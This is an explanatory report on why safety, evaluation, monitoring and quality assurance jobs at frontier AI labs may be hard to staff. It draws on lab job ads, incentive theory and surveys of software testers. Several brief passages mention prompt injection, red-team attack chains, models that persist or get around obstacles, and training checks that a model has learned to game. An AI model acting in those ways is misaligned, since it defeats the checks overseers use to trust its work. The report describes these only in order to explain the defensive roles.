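# Why safety and quality assurance work is hard to staff in AI labs

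## The jobs in question and the claim made about them

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their researchers first train a model on a very large body of text, then train it further by scoring its attempts at tasks (reinforcement learning). Engineers turn the result into a product. People in a second set of jobs test the model to find out what it can do, attack it to find its faults, watch how customers use it, investigate misuse, check the training data and make sure each release goes through its safety reviews.

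People often argue that labs will struggle to hire and keep good people for this second set of jobs because pay, promotion and admiration go to those who build. Labs depend on the people in these jobs to find out whether a model is dangerous before the public gets it, so a lasting shortage would itself be a safety problem. Whether the argument is right depends a good deal on which jobs and what kind of shortage people have in mind.

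### What people in these jobs do

Labs describe the work in job ads meant to attract applicants, so a real week probably involves more meetings and tedium than the descriptions below suggest.

Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. An evaluator starts from a threat model, an account of who might do harm with the system and how. She then assembles tasks, writes the marking scheme, builds the grader (the program that marks the answers) and advises on what score should count as a warning. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants its evaluation engineers to do all of this for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks, and to keep old evaluations from becoming outdated or breaking unnoticed. At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, similar work includes writing scripts that generate test questions and running experiments that inform the Responsible Scaling Policy,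 the company's framework for deciding when a model is safe to train and release.

Red-teaming is attacking a system to find its faults before an enemy does. Anthropic's job posting *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) describes an engineer who acts as a criminal would, picking a goal such as payment fraud and chaining several small weaknesses together to reach it. The engineer then explains to the product and policy teams what to fix, and also writes software that repeats the tests automatically.

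Monitoring begins once customers are using the model. According to Anthropic, engineers write programs that flag unwanted behaviour, and analysts review the flagged cases by hand. Some harms are not visible in any single conversation, so the job described in Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) includes building systems to catch coordinated cyber attacks and influence operations.

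Investigators handle cases that the automatic systems do not. The job in OpenAI's *Technical Abuse Investigator* is to search large datasets for signs of abuse, write briefs for the legal and policy teams, and turn one-off discoveries into tools that colleagues can reuse. Investigators take turns on call outside working hours, and some of what they read is sexual or violent. A related post, OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator (AI Self Improvement Risk)*, concerns cases where the model itself plans over many steps, persists, or finds a way around an obstacle.

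Safeguards consist largely of classifiers, which are programs that sort requests and answers into harmful and harmless. Staff also build defences against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. Before each launch, someone has to configure, test and scale the classifiers on every platform. Anthropic expects that person to weigh protection against computing capacity and delay while the launch is under way.

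Data quality is the most varied of these jobs. An engineer in Anthropic's *Software Engineer, RL Data* role spends some weeks on data pipelines and others adjusting prompts until the output is good, or sitting with a research team and fixing whatever gets in its way. Sample projects include repairing quality checks that a model has learned to game and making it possible for a busy expert to check a training task in under five minutes.

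Release assurance is closer to project management. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* tracks the risk table, mitigations, monitoring plan and decision points for each launch. A counterpart at Anthropic runs the cycle of evaluations, risk reports, readiness checks and board approvals that the company's scaling policy requires.

A single job can combine several of these functions. For example, Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations* role covers evaluation, red-teaming, mitigation and monitoring.

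### Building and non-building work

The seven functions are all non-building work, which in this report means work that produces knowledge about a system or protection against its failures. Building work produces new capabilities or features, and capabilities work is the part of it meant to make AI models able to do more. The distinction between building and non-building work doesn't depend on who writes code, since a red-teamer or a monitoring engineer may write as much of it as anyone in the company. Three examples are hard to classify this way.

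Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model by reverse-engineering the procedures it has learned. This work produces knowledge, so it is non-building work, but builders can use that knowledge. The interpretability team at Anthropic works with the company's safety researchers and also has a project on model architectures with the group that does the first, largest stage of training. The essay *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* relays a report by Marius Hobbhahn and a co-author that two capabilities papers took their core motivation from Anthropic's work on induction heads, which are components of a language model that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text. The original research is still non-building work when others use it this way, but an interpretability researcher can earn credit from builders, which a fraud investigator mostly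 cannot.

Evaluation software is harder to classify. A test for a model consists of a task and a grader, as does a reinforcement-learning exercise, so the same code can measure a finished model or help train one to do the task better. OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* is on the team that trains the company's agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer), which OpenAI calls the place "where new model capabilities get made". The engineer designs tests and also helps steer the largest training runs, so the job is mostly building. The OpenAI engineer who tests for biological and cyber risks is doing non-building work, although the two might write much the same programs. Counting every job ad with "evals" in the title as a safety job would therefore give the wrong number.

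Under the definition, training a model to refuse harmful requests is not building, because its purpose is protection and the model gains no new ability, even though it uses the same methods as other training and produces a changed model. In OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* role, for example, researchers turn real failures into training signals so that agents stop repeating them. MATS Research, an organisation that trains newcomers to AI safety, found in interviews in late 2025 that people who put safety measures into production models must reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Unlike monitoring, this work ships inside the product, where colleagues can see it. If invisibility is what lowers a job's standing, refusal training should lose less standing than monitoring does.

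Safety work and non-building work therefore overlap only partly. Quality control of training data is non-building work, yet Anthropic wants it to serve "both capabilities and safety", and in the ad for its reinforcement-learning data team Anthropic calls the work dual-use because it also advances general capabilities. The same team hopes to make Claude better at AI safety research, which would be capabilities work with a safety motive. So a lab could have a large and admired safety department while its monitoring and quality posts went unfilled, and a headcount of "safety staff" would not reveal the shortage.

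### What "hard to staff" can mean

People who call these jobs hard to staff may mean that posts stay vacant for a long time, that few suitable people apply, that those who take the job soon leave, or that the best of them move to other work. Each claim needs different evidence, and any one can be true without the others.

Vacancies are the easiest to observe and to misread. Anthropic first published its ad for Safeguards engineers in October 2025 and was still updating it in August 2026, but the company was seeking several engineers and may have hired many people through the ad in those ten months. The number of suitable applicants is a better measure but is seldom public. Turnover has to be compared with the rate among builders, because if they leave just as fast, a high rate is little evidence of a problem particular to non-building work. Drift is the hardest to detect, because a team can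 stay fully staffed for years while its strongest members move one by one to model training and weaker recruits replace them.

The word "reward" also needs defining, because it covers pay, status and authority. Pay is salary, bonus and shares. Status is the respect that a job commands among colleagues and in the profession. Authority is the power to delay, change or stop a release or a project. A job can offer one of these without the others. Anthropic calls the job of running its scaling policy one of its "most consequential program management roles", which is a claim to status, but the board gives the approvals in that process. OpenAI lists coordinating, tracking and designing processes among the duties of its safety program manager, but lists no power to hold back a launch. Employers that are still looking for staff can also pay well. METR, which evaluates AI models from outside the labs,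 recruits with base salaries "competitive with top AI labs".

Dull work isn't a reliable sign of low status either. Anthropic warns applicants for its data-quality post about "unglamorous operational work", and OpenAI gives a similar warning to applicants for a team that builds new capabilities. People seem more willing to do dull work when it gives them a part in building the next model.

### The argument step by step

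With the terms fixed, the argument runs as follows:

1. Success in non-building work is hard to see.
2. Employers pay and promote people less for what is hard to see.
3. The work also has lower status among colleagues.
4. Able people respond by avoiding these jobs or leaving them.
5. The work suffers.

The first premise rests on the fact that a prevented failure leaves nothing to show, and it fits some of the seven functions better than others. A red-teamer who breaks into a product has a result to show the same day, and Anthropic requires applicants to have a public body of work, such as published vulnerabilities. OpenAI measures an investigator's success by investigations completed and by how much more efficient the investigator makes the rest of the team, which is harder to count. For someone who maintains a monitoring system, a quiet month may mean that the system works, that nobody attacked,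 or that it missed everything.

Premises 2 and 3 are separate claims, since a lab could pay its monitoring engineers as much as its model trainers and the trainers might still look down on them. If only premise 2 holds, the lab can fix the problem by raising pay. If only premise 3 holds, higher pay may attract applicants without changing what their colleagues think of them, and the lab will have to keep paying the premium.

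The fourth premise is about selection, the way a job's rewards determine who applies, accepts and stays. It assumes that able people care enough about pay and standing to act on them. Some care more about other things. Anthropic, for example, looks for Safeguards engineers who "are worried about misuse risks", and someone with that worry may prefer the job to a more prestigious one. Such people weaken the premise only if there are enough of them with the right skills. OpenAI tells applicants for its agent-safety post that they need no earlier experience in safety, which could mean that there are too few committed specialists, or equally that the company wants good engineers whatever their background.

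The last step needs more support than it usually gets. A small team of excellent people might do all the monitoring a lab needs, in which case having few applicants would do no harm. Managers might also ignore the good work of a full team, which would not be a staffing problem.

### Rival explanations

Four other explanations could produce the same empty chairs.

The skills may be scarce. Anthropic wants a red-teamer who has experience breaking into web applications and tricking language models, and a record of discovering new kinds of attack. OpenAI asks its abuse investigators for five years in the field and deep expertise in at least two domains from a list that includes terrorism, fraud and encryption. Few people have either combination of skills and experience, regardless of the job's status.

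These jobs may be hard to fill because the hiring bar is high and employers turn applicants down. MATS Research reached roughly this conclusion about AI safety from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many talented junior researchers are entering the field, but organisations have too few senior people to supervise them, so they hire only people who need little supervision and whom someone they trust can vouch for. AI tools may raise the bar further, since experienced engineers can tell when a model has written bad code, while juniors often accept it. Some larger organisations also had room for more people but could not get the headcount approved. Labs rely heavily on engineers they already employ to put safety measures into production, which leaves outsiders little chance of getting that work.

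This evidence counts only weakly against the simplest form of premise 4, in which nobody good wants the work. MATS presents its findings as a synthesis of impressions, and it has an interest in talent pipelines because it runs training programmes. More importantly, it asked about AI safety, and mostly about technical research. That many young people want to do alignment research is little evidence of how many want to maintain a classifier or go on call for abuse cases.

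The third rival explanation is that these jobs carry little authority. A person in release assurance may be well paid and respected by her colleagues, and still resign after a second launch goes ahead against her advice.

The fourth is objection to the employer. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, says in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that a job at such a company may be the best option for some of its readers and that some of these jobs may be extremely harmful. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* extends the objection to safety jobs, arguing that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies sell them, and that research into a dangerous capability can inspire a colleague to build it. Readers who are persuaded by this will refuse a safety post at a lab however much status it carries. The objection probably hurts recruitment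 for non-building posts more than for building ones, because the people most worried about AI are natural recruits for non-building posts.

Each explanation predicts something different about who applies, who leaves and what would help.

| Explanation | Who applies | Where leavers go | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reward and status | Few able people, though many have the skills | Building jobs, often in the same lab | Better pay, promotion and recognition |
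| Scarce skills | Few qualified people at any employer | The same kind of job at a rival that pays more | Training and time |
| High hiring bar | Many, including good ones whom the lab rejects | No particular pattern | More supervisors and more headcount |
| Weak authority | Normal numbers at first, fewer as word spreads | Checking jobs with more power | A real say over releases |
| Objection to the employer | Few at the lab, many at outside safety organisations | Non-profits, universities or government | A change in the company's conduct |

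Pay alone cannot show whether the work has low status. A high salary for monitoring engineers could reflect scarce skills, or it could reflect low status, because an employer may have to pay extra to make up for an unattractive feature of a job (economists call this a compensating differential). A low salary might mean that the lab does not value the work, or that people like it enough to accept less. The best evidence would come from a lab that offered the same engineers a building post and a non-building post at equal pay and recorded which they took, since skill and employer would then be the same. Records of internal transfers come close, but the labs that hold them have little reason to publish them. Without those records, the best evidence comes from an employer that changed one thing, such as the pay scale or the power to stop a release, and left the rest as it was.

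## Why preventing failures earns less credit than building

Preventing failures may earn less credit than building because success is hard to see. Researchers in economics, management and sociology have identified several ways this could happen, mostly by studying factories, sales forces, lawyers and scientists. The remedy depends on the explanation, and one explanation implies that an unpopular checking job should pay more than a building job.

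### Judging a checker by her record

A manager who wants to reward good checking often has little to go on except whether anything went wrong, which is weak evidence. Suppose a release has a 4% chance of causing a serious failure if the checking is worthless and a 2% chance if it is good. The probability that ten releases in a row pass without a serious failure is then 82% (0.98^10) with good checking and 66% (0.96^10) with worthless checking.

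So a clean record over ten releases favours the good checker by a ratio of only 1.23. A manager who first thought a good checker and a worthless one equally likely should now be 55% confident that she has a good one. To reach odds of ten to one, she would need about 112 clean releases, or more than nine years of monthly releases.

A failure is twice as likely with worthless checking as with good checking, so one failure cancels out the evidence of good checking from about 34 clean releases. Even the good checker has an 18% chance of at least one failure in ten releases. Yet if a serious failure costs $100 million, she saves the company an average of $2 million per release.

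Builders are much easier to judge. Suppose that a good builder's features work 80% of the time and a poor one's 40%, which is also a factor of two. A good builder is then about 28 times as likely as a poor one to have exactly eight of ten features work. The manager learns more from builders' results because working and non-working features are both common, whereas serious failures are rare whoever does the checking.

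The problem is therefore much smaller for common faults. If faults spoiled 40% of releases under worthless checking and 20% under good checking, ten clean releases in a row would be nearly 18 times as likely under good checking. A manager can also plant faults to test a checker. The good checker in the first example catches half of all serious faults, so she would almost certainly find at least one of ten planted ones, while a worthless checker would find none. But planted faults test only for the kinds of failure somebody has already thought of.

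The calculation also assumes that the manager hears about every serious failure, which may not be true in monitoring. An engineer who builds a better monitor will report more incidents than one whose monitor misses them, so the better engineer may look worse in the incident record.

### One engineer with two tasks

If a manager can see what employees build but not what they check, paying them for what she sees may lead them to check less. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduce the problem with the example of schoolteachers. Teachers who are paid by their pupils' test scores may spend less time on curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't cover.

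In the model, an employee divides her effort among several tasks. Effort has a private cost to her. The employer gets the benefit but sees only noisy measures of what she did, and pays her a fixed salary plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. Because she dislikes risk, the employer has to compensate her for a bonus that depends partly on luck. The best bonus is the one that leaves the two of them with the most to share, after subtracting the cost of her effort and the cost of the risk. If there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first, the best bonus on the first task is

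α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r · σ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task becomes more burdensome as the employee does more of it, and C₁₂ is the extra burden that work on one task adds to the other. Her dislike of risk is r, and the noise in the measure is σ².

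With only one task, the numerator would be B₁. The term after the minus sign is the value of the unmeasured work she gives up to pursue the bonus. If that term is large enough, the best bonus is zero or negative, even if the measured task is useful and the measure is perfect.

In another example with assumed numbers, an engineer divides 40 hours a week between features and checks, and her manager can count only the features. The company values her week at $10 times her feature hours times her checking hours, so neither kind of work is worth anything without the other. On a flat salary she would split her time evenly. Moving one hour from checks to features lowers her satisfaction by the equivalent of $5, and each further hour lowers it by $5 more than the last. If she gets a bonus for features, she moves hours until the next one would lower her satisfaction by more than the bonus it earns.

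| Bonus per feature hour | Hours on features | Hours on checks | Value of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | $4,000 |
| $25 | 25 | 15 | $3,750 |
| $50 | 30 | 10 | $3,000 |
| $100 | 40 | 0 | $0 |

At a bonus of $50, the manager counts 50% more feature hours from her, but the value of her work falls by a quarter. The formula also gives a best bonus of zero, however well the manager can measure features. At an even split, one more hour of either task is worth $200, and each hour on features takes one hour away from checks, so C₁₂/C₂₂ is 1 and the top line is 200 − 200. If an hour on features were always worth $50 more than an hour on checks, perhaps because another team also tests the product, the best bonus would be $50 with a perfect measure and less with a noisy one.

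Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result for a contractor who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worth nothing without those qualities, and any time spent on one thing is taken from the other, the owner should pay a flat fee. This holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, but only if he will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

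Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from other trades. Electronics firms were most likely to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent agents, where managers found individual sales hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus. Both patterns fit their model, but other researchers had already reported them, and explaining known facts is an easier test than predicting new ones.

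An employer who understood this would pay engineers a flat salary, which gives them no reason to neglect checks. So the model explains neglected checks only if something else rewards features, such as a promotion committee that counts launches or the admiration of colleagues. Admiration works like a bonus the company didn't choose to offer. If admiration for shipping features is worth $50 an hour to the engineer in the table, she will cut her checking to 10 hours even on a flat salary.

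The result changes when separate people do the two tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom model an employer who divides many small tasks between two identical employees, and find that she should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other. She can then pay the builder a strong bonus without drawing effort away from the checks. The checker gets weaker bonuses and works less hard. A lab with dedicated evaluation and monitoring teams has split the work roughly this way, so the multitask problem should be worst among engineers who still have to check their own work.

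Weaker bonuses narrow the pay gap between the best checkers and the average ones, though they need not lower checkers' pay overall, since the employer can raise their salaries. Suppose both jobs pay $300,000 on average, but the best builders earn $500,000 and the best checkers $320,000. An engineer who expects to be among the best then has a good reason to build. Holmstrom and Milgrom don't prove this last step, because the two employees in their model are identical, but the argument about AI labs depends on it.

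The model can also fail when the tasks help each other. An engineer who writes tests as she goes may finish features faster, in which case a bonus for features will also lead her to write more tests. Where bonuses don't work, an employer can use rules, such as requiring a second engineer to review all code before it ships. Holmstrom and Milgrom expect more such rules where performance is hard to measure. But a reviewer can follow the review rule without checking the code carefully. An employer also can't always divide the tasks between people, because anyone who builds can usually go faster by taking less care.

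### From pressure to firefighting

In the multitask model, the employer understands the trade-off, but Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, describe companies that did not. Over a decade, the researchers carried out more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, chemicals, oil, semiconductors and telecommunications to find out why programmes for improving how companies work so seldom produced results.

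Repenning and Sterman describe a pattern they call the capability trap. Output depends on the hours people work and on their capability, meaning how much good output each hour yields. When output falls short of the target, managers press people to produce more. People give up breaks and evenings first, and once they have no more hours to give, they skip maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises at first because capability takes months or years to decay. Later the neglected machines break down more often, output falls short again, and managers press harder.

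Managers in the trap also overestimate how much pressure increases effort. In Repenning and Sterman's example, managers want six more productive hours a week from each person. Staff find two by cutting breaks and the other four by skipping improvement work. The managers see six hours' worth of extra output and attribute all of it to greater effort, which overstates the effect of pressure by a factor of three, and they conclude that people had been slacking. This is worse than the uninformative clean record, because cutting prevention improves the figures for a while.

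In such a company, people earn credit by rescuing failing projects. The article's title comes from an engineer at a car company. A project leader told Repenning and Sterman that the company's culture "rewards the heroes" and that this was how the leader had been promoted. Over time the rescuers fill the senior posts, and they tend to favour others like themselves. Software testers make similar complaints about credit.

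Some work other than building does earn credit. Colleagues admire someone who gets a broken service running again at three in the morning. So the disadvantage falls on prevention in particular. In an AI lab, an investigator who stops an attack in progress probably gets more credit than an engineer whose classifier kept an attacker from achieving anything.

The best figures come from maintenance. In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10–15% less. A team there simulated the problem and turned the simulation into a game that showed staff how planned maintenance could raise costs at first and cut them later. At the plants that took up the programme by the end of 1993, the time between pump failures rose an average of 12% with each doubling of operating experience, and direct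 maintenance costs fell 20%. At 23 comparable plants without the programme, the time between failures rose 5% with each doubling, and costs rose 7%. BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, used the same methods from 1994. Its maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, but pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998.

These comparisons are not experiments, and Repenning and Sterman don't explain how the Du Pont plants came to adopt the programme, so keener managers may account for some of the difference. At Lima, BP announced partway through that it would close the refinery, which gave the staff who stayed another reason to change how they worked. The evidence about credit is weaker still, because it comes only from interviews and includes no promotion records.

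People at Lima also got credit for prevention. A refinery with hundreds of pump failures a year can count the drop, and the improvement impressed another company enough that it bought the refinery and kept it open. A lab that expects a serious failure once in several years has no similar drop to count, although it could count smaller failures, such as harmful requests that got past a filter.

The trap arises when the same people have to choose between production and prevention. A separate evaluation team has its own hours, which engineers on a deadline can't use up, but managers can still reassign the team. In the chemical plants, managers cut planned maintenance to save money, and when breakdowns increased, they moved mechanics from the remaining maintenance to repairs. A lab would do the same if it lent its evaluators to a late launch and never fully returned them to evaluation work.

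### Status and pay

Managers can't see good checking, and colleagues can look down on work even when they do see it. The sociologist Andrew Abbott offered an explanation in 1981, which later writers call the professional purity thesis. As *Work and Honor in the Law* (Sandefur 2001) describes it, a profession forms around a core of abstract knowledge, and its members esteem work that is free of outside considerations. A lawyer who argues a fine point of doctrine would rank above one who spends the day calming a client.

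In an AI lab, the core would presumably be knowledge of how models learn. Research on training methods would then rank high, and so would interpretability, even though it doesn't involve building. An abuse investigator, who deals with lawyers and angry customers, would rank low, as would an engineer who builds the billing page. If Abbott is right, builders don't always rank above checkers, and a lab's checking jobs may differ in standing as much from one another as they do from building jobs.

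Sandefur tested Abbott's thesis on lawyers in Chicago, against the rival view that prestige comes from having powerful clients. She found support for both: lawyers esteemed pure work, but they also looked up to those who served large, wealthy organisations and down on those who served people with little money or power. *Professional Impurities*, a book chapter on Abbott's thesis, disputes the link between purity and status and argues that some impure work raises a professional's standing. At an AI lab, briefing ministers on the dangers of a new model is very impure work, but it may well make the person who does it important. Applying this research to AI labs means extending it from law, an old profession with licences and courts, to a field that has neither, so it can only suggest explanations to investigate.

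Low status should raise a job's pay. If engineers would give up $30,000 a year for the greater respect that builders get, a lab that pays builders $300,000 has to offer equally skilled engineers $330,000 to do checking work. The extra $30,000 is a compensating differential, like the extra pay for night shifts or dangerous work. Its size depends on how much the last person the lab needs to hire, rather than the average engineer, values that respect. If enough good people don't care about it, the lab needs no premium.

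A good checker may ask for more than a builder earns, but a manager who can't tell from a clean record whether a checker is good or worthless has little reason to pay it. The post then stays empty or goes to someone who couldn't get the building job. This can happen even if a lab's managers care about safety and would gladly pay for a good checker if they could recognise one.

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, measured a similar trade-off, but for research freedom rather than status. Comparing salaries across scientists would be misleading, because the best ones may get both higher pay and more freedom, so Stern compared job offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship at a leading university or medical centre, and his main sample had 164 offers to 66 people. He recorded each offer's salary, whether the employer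 allowed scientists to publish, how strongly it encouraged them to, and whether they could continue their own projects.

Across different people, salary and freedom had a small positive relation that could easily have been chance, but the relation turned negative when Stern compared only offers to the same person. One of his main estimates was −0.19 in the logarithm of salary, which means a salary about 17% lower. Williams (2015) rounds the −0.19 to a 20% discount at science-oriented employers in *Scientific workforce*, her lecture notes for an MIT course. The negative relation also held among non-academic offers alone. The ideal test for labs described earlier would also compare offers to the same person.

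His sample is small, though, and the discount may not reflect a love of science. Williams points out that publications also show future employers how good a scientist is, so a young biologist who takes less money to publish may be investing in her career. The same concern could make some checking jobs less attractive. A monitoring engineer who can't describe her work in public, because attackers would read it too, has less to show her next employer than a colleague whose name is on a famous model. She might want more pay for that reason even if nobody looked down on her work.

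Scientists also differ a great deal in what they want. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, found that only some of the more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral candidates they studied were unwilling to give up publishing. *The Price of Silence* (2011) reports that scientists who publish mainly to advance knowledge want more money to stop than those who publish mainly for their careers, and that more able scientists want more than less able ones. If scientists value recognition as they value publishing, the best candidates will be the first to choose building over checking in a lab that pays the same for both.

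But people also choose jobs that suit them. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) reports that doctoral students who preferred industry to academia cared less about academic science and more about salary, resources and work closer to a product. Safety and quality assurance jobs may likewise attract engineers who care little about status, though none of these studies can show whether these engineers are as good as those who take other jobs.

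A sense of mission can instead lower the pay needed to fill checking jobs. Suppose some of the engineers in the earlier example are worried enough about AI to give up $50,000 a year to work on preventing harm. They would take the checking job at $280,000, even though it has low status and the building job pays $300,000. This is plausible because Stern's biologists seem to have treated research freedom as part of their pay, although he did not study mission. A low salary for checkers therefore does not prove that the lab looks down on the work.

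Engineers who accept lower pay because they are committed to the work can also hide a shortage for a time. If the lab needs ten checkers and only six such engineers are available, it can fill six posts at $280,000 but not the other four. Filling those would take $330,000, and the first six would probably then ask for the same. A manager who remembers how easy the first six were to hire may well conclude that no more good people are available.

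## Software testers: pay, standing and who wants the job

Software testing is probably the closest large occupation to the checking jobs at AI labs. Testers work out how a program might fail, run it to see whether it does, and report the faults to its developers. For about ten years, researchers have surveyed students and engineers about whether they want this work. Most of the surveys come from Luiz Fernando Capretz, a professor of software engineering at Western University in Canada, and his frequent co-author Pradeep Waychal. The surveys show that the job is unpopular in some places, but they give much less support to the idea that engineers everywhere avoid it.

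### How many students want to be testers

The surveys share a short questionnaire. Students list up to three advantages and three drawbacks of a testing career, then rate how likely they are to take one up, from "certainly not" to "certainly yes". *Myths and Facts about a Career in Software Testing* (de Souza Santos, Capretz and colleagues, 2023) combines answers from 648 students in seven countries.

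| Country | Students | Yes or certainly yes | Maybe | No or certainly not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 82 | 40% | 52% | 8% |
| Brazil | 92 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| United Arab Emirates | 132 | 23% | 53% | 24% |
| Pakistan | 88 | 22% | 47% | 31% |
| Canada | 85 | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| India | 70 | 7% | 47% | 46% |
| China | 99 | 2% | 74% | 24% |

Students' most common answer overall was "maybe", but interest varied by country. In Malaysia, five times as many students wanted a testing career as ruled it out, while in Brazil and the Emirates the two groups were about equal.

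The researchers often describe their results as worse than they are. De Souza Santos and colleagues write that students with no interest in testing always far outnumber those who choose it, but this is untrue of three of the seven countries. *What Pakistani Computer Science and Software Engineering Students Think about Software Testing?* (Capretz and Gilal, 2022) calls the number who refused "overwhelming", though it was 31%. *What UAE Software Students Think about Software Testing* (Capretz, Harous and Nassif, 2022) reports that students in the Emirates are more negative than students elsewhere, though far more of them said yes than in Canada, India or China.

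One possible reason for the spread is teaching. *Social Aspects of Software Testing* (Capretz, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that the Malaysian students were finishing a course on software testing when they answered, while the Indian and Chinese students had never taken one. The evidence that teaching made the difference is thin. Some of the Canadian students had apparently taken a course too, because a few gave a terrible one as their reason for refusing. Students who fill in a form at the end of a testing course may also speak well of testing out of politeness.

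The Chinese figure needs particular caution. Almost half of Chinese undergraduates go on to graduate study, so many of the undecided students may not have been thinking about jobs. The Chinese students also seem to have read the scale differently from students elsewhere, since 24% chose "certainly not" and nobody chose the milder "no". The difference between 2% in China and 7% in India therefore means very little.

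Chance alone is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. If the students were random samples, the true share saying yes would probably lie between 3% and 16% in India and between 30% and 51% in Malaysia. But the researchers surveyed students they could easily reach, at one college in India, one degree programme in Canada and two universities in Malaysia. The table therefore compares a few groups of students, and students at another college in the same country might answer differently.

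A low share of willing students also doesn't prove a shortage of testers. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, testers held about 187,600 jobs in 2025 and developers about 1.7 million, so testers make up roughly a tenth of the two groups. If 9% of new graduates wanted to test, as in Canada, they could fill most of that tenth without anyone who answered "maybe", but employers would have very little choice among them.

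Two missing comparisons limit what the surveys can show about AI labs. Capretz cites earlier studies in which testing was among the least popular software roles, but the students in these surveys didn't rate any other job on the same scale. The papers also don't compare the grades of students who said yes with those of students who said no. The argument about labs is that the most able people go elsewhere, and the share of students who are willing, whether high or low, doesn't show whether that is true.

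### What "second-class citizen" means

The Indian study has the most direct evidence about status. In *Why a testing career is not the first choices of engineers?*, Waychal and Capretz (2016) surveyed 73 computer engineering students at one of the top-ranked colleges in its state, just before campus recruiting season, about whether they would choose a testing career. Of the 70 who gave usable answers, none said "certainly yes", five said "yes", 33 "maybe", 22 "no" and 10 "certainly not". Testing jobs were not scarce, since one Indian job site was advertising more than 15,000 openings.

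Waychal and Capretz also asked 22 working testers from various companies in one city to list the advantages and drawbacks of their profession. They then sorted everyone's free-text answers into categories.

| What they named | Students | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| Work that requires thinking | 47% | 59% |
| Chances to learn | 37% | 55% |
| Important work | 17% | 50% |
| Second-class standing | 36% | 73% |
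| Tedium | 27% | 9% |
| Stress or time pressure | 7% | 41% |

Ten of the 22 students who answered "no" listed thinking as an advantage of the job, so they refused for reasons other than finding the work mindless.

The category of second-class standing includes complaints that testers have no part in decisions, earn less, are promoted more slowly and seem less important to their colleagues. Testers also complain that they get the blame for bad products while developers get the credit for good ones, and that managers cut testing time when developers finish late. *Analyzing Popularity of Software Testing Careers in Canada* (Waychal, Capretz and Pardeshi, 2018) reports that one survey respondent described test teams working several weekends of overtime before a release and added that people tease that "monkeys can do this kind of work".

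The 73% figure combines pay, status and authority, so it doesn't show which of the three bothers testers most. Raising evaluators' salaries at an AI lab would address the complaint about pay, but the evaluators would still get the blame for failures and have no say in releases.

Fewer students mentioned standing elsewhere. The share was 25% in Pakistan, 7% in Malaysia (Capretz, Basri and colleagues, 2020, *What Malaysian Software Students Think about Testing?*) and 6% in the Emirates. In China, standing made up less than 5% of all the drawbacks students listed (Capretz, Waychal and Jia, 2019, *Comparing Popularity of Testing Careers among Canadian, Chinese, Indian Students*).

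Students outside India seem to be put off testing more by the work they imagine than by its low standing, though this is a rough comparison of only a few countries. A quarter of the Pakistani students named second-class standing as a drawback, yet 22% still said yes to the job. Only 2% of the Chinese students said yes, and they hardly mentioned standing; complexity and tedium made up 72% of the drawbacks they named. Half of the students in the Emirates called testing tedious, and tedium and lack of creativity made up half of the Canadian students' drawbacks.

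### Would better information attract people or deter them?

Waychal and Capretz think that students already understand the job reasonably well, and that talking to working testers might put off even more of them. Testers complained about their standing twice as often as students did, so the job has a drawback that many students haven't heard about. De Souza Santos and colleagues, including Capretz, conclude instead that students believe myths about testing and would like the job better if they understood it.

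For the 2023 paper, De Souza Santos and colleagues surveyed 63 people in the software industry, who had an average of 8.7 years' experience. They included testers, programmers, managers, architects and designers. Among the testers, 93% said they meant to keep working in testing and 7% said "maybe". The main attractions they named were challenging tasks (22%) and the number of jobs available (19%). Their main complaints were lack of recognition (21%), uncompetitive salaries (19%), low visibility (16%) and poor management (13%). The researchers conclude that testers like their tasks but dislike how the industry treats them.

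The 93% is a poor guide to how many people stay in testing, because the survey left out anyone who had already quit. Suppose 100 people start out as testers and 70 leave within five years. If 28 of the remaining 30 plan to stay, a survey of those 30 would give a figure of 93%, even though most of the original group had left. The researchers also recruited people through their professional contacts, who passed the questionnaire on to colleagues. Three of the four researchers had ties to a school that trains software testers, so their contacts may have been unusually keen on the profession.

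The results are very different when respondents are not chosen for being testers. Capretz, Waychal and colleagues (2021), in *International Comparative Studies on the Software Testing Profession*, surveyed 198 such software professionals in Canada, China and Cuba. In Canada 25% said they would take a testing career, compared with 22% in Cuba and 15% in China. More people refused than accepted in all three countries, and in Cuba 64% refused.

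The Canadian result still fits poorly with the view that knowledge of the industry deters people. The professionals, who had graduated from a software engineering programme at Western University, were more willing to test than the students in the Canadian survey. But the numbers are small, with five of 20 professionals and eight of 85 students (9%) saying yes. The professionals were also asked about continuing in testing as well as starting, so some of the five may already have been testers.

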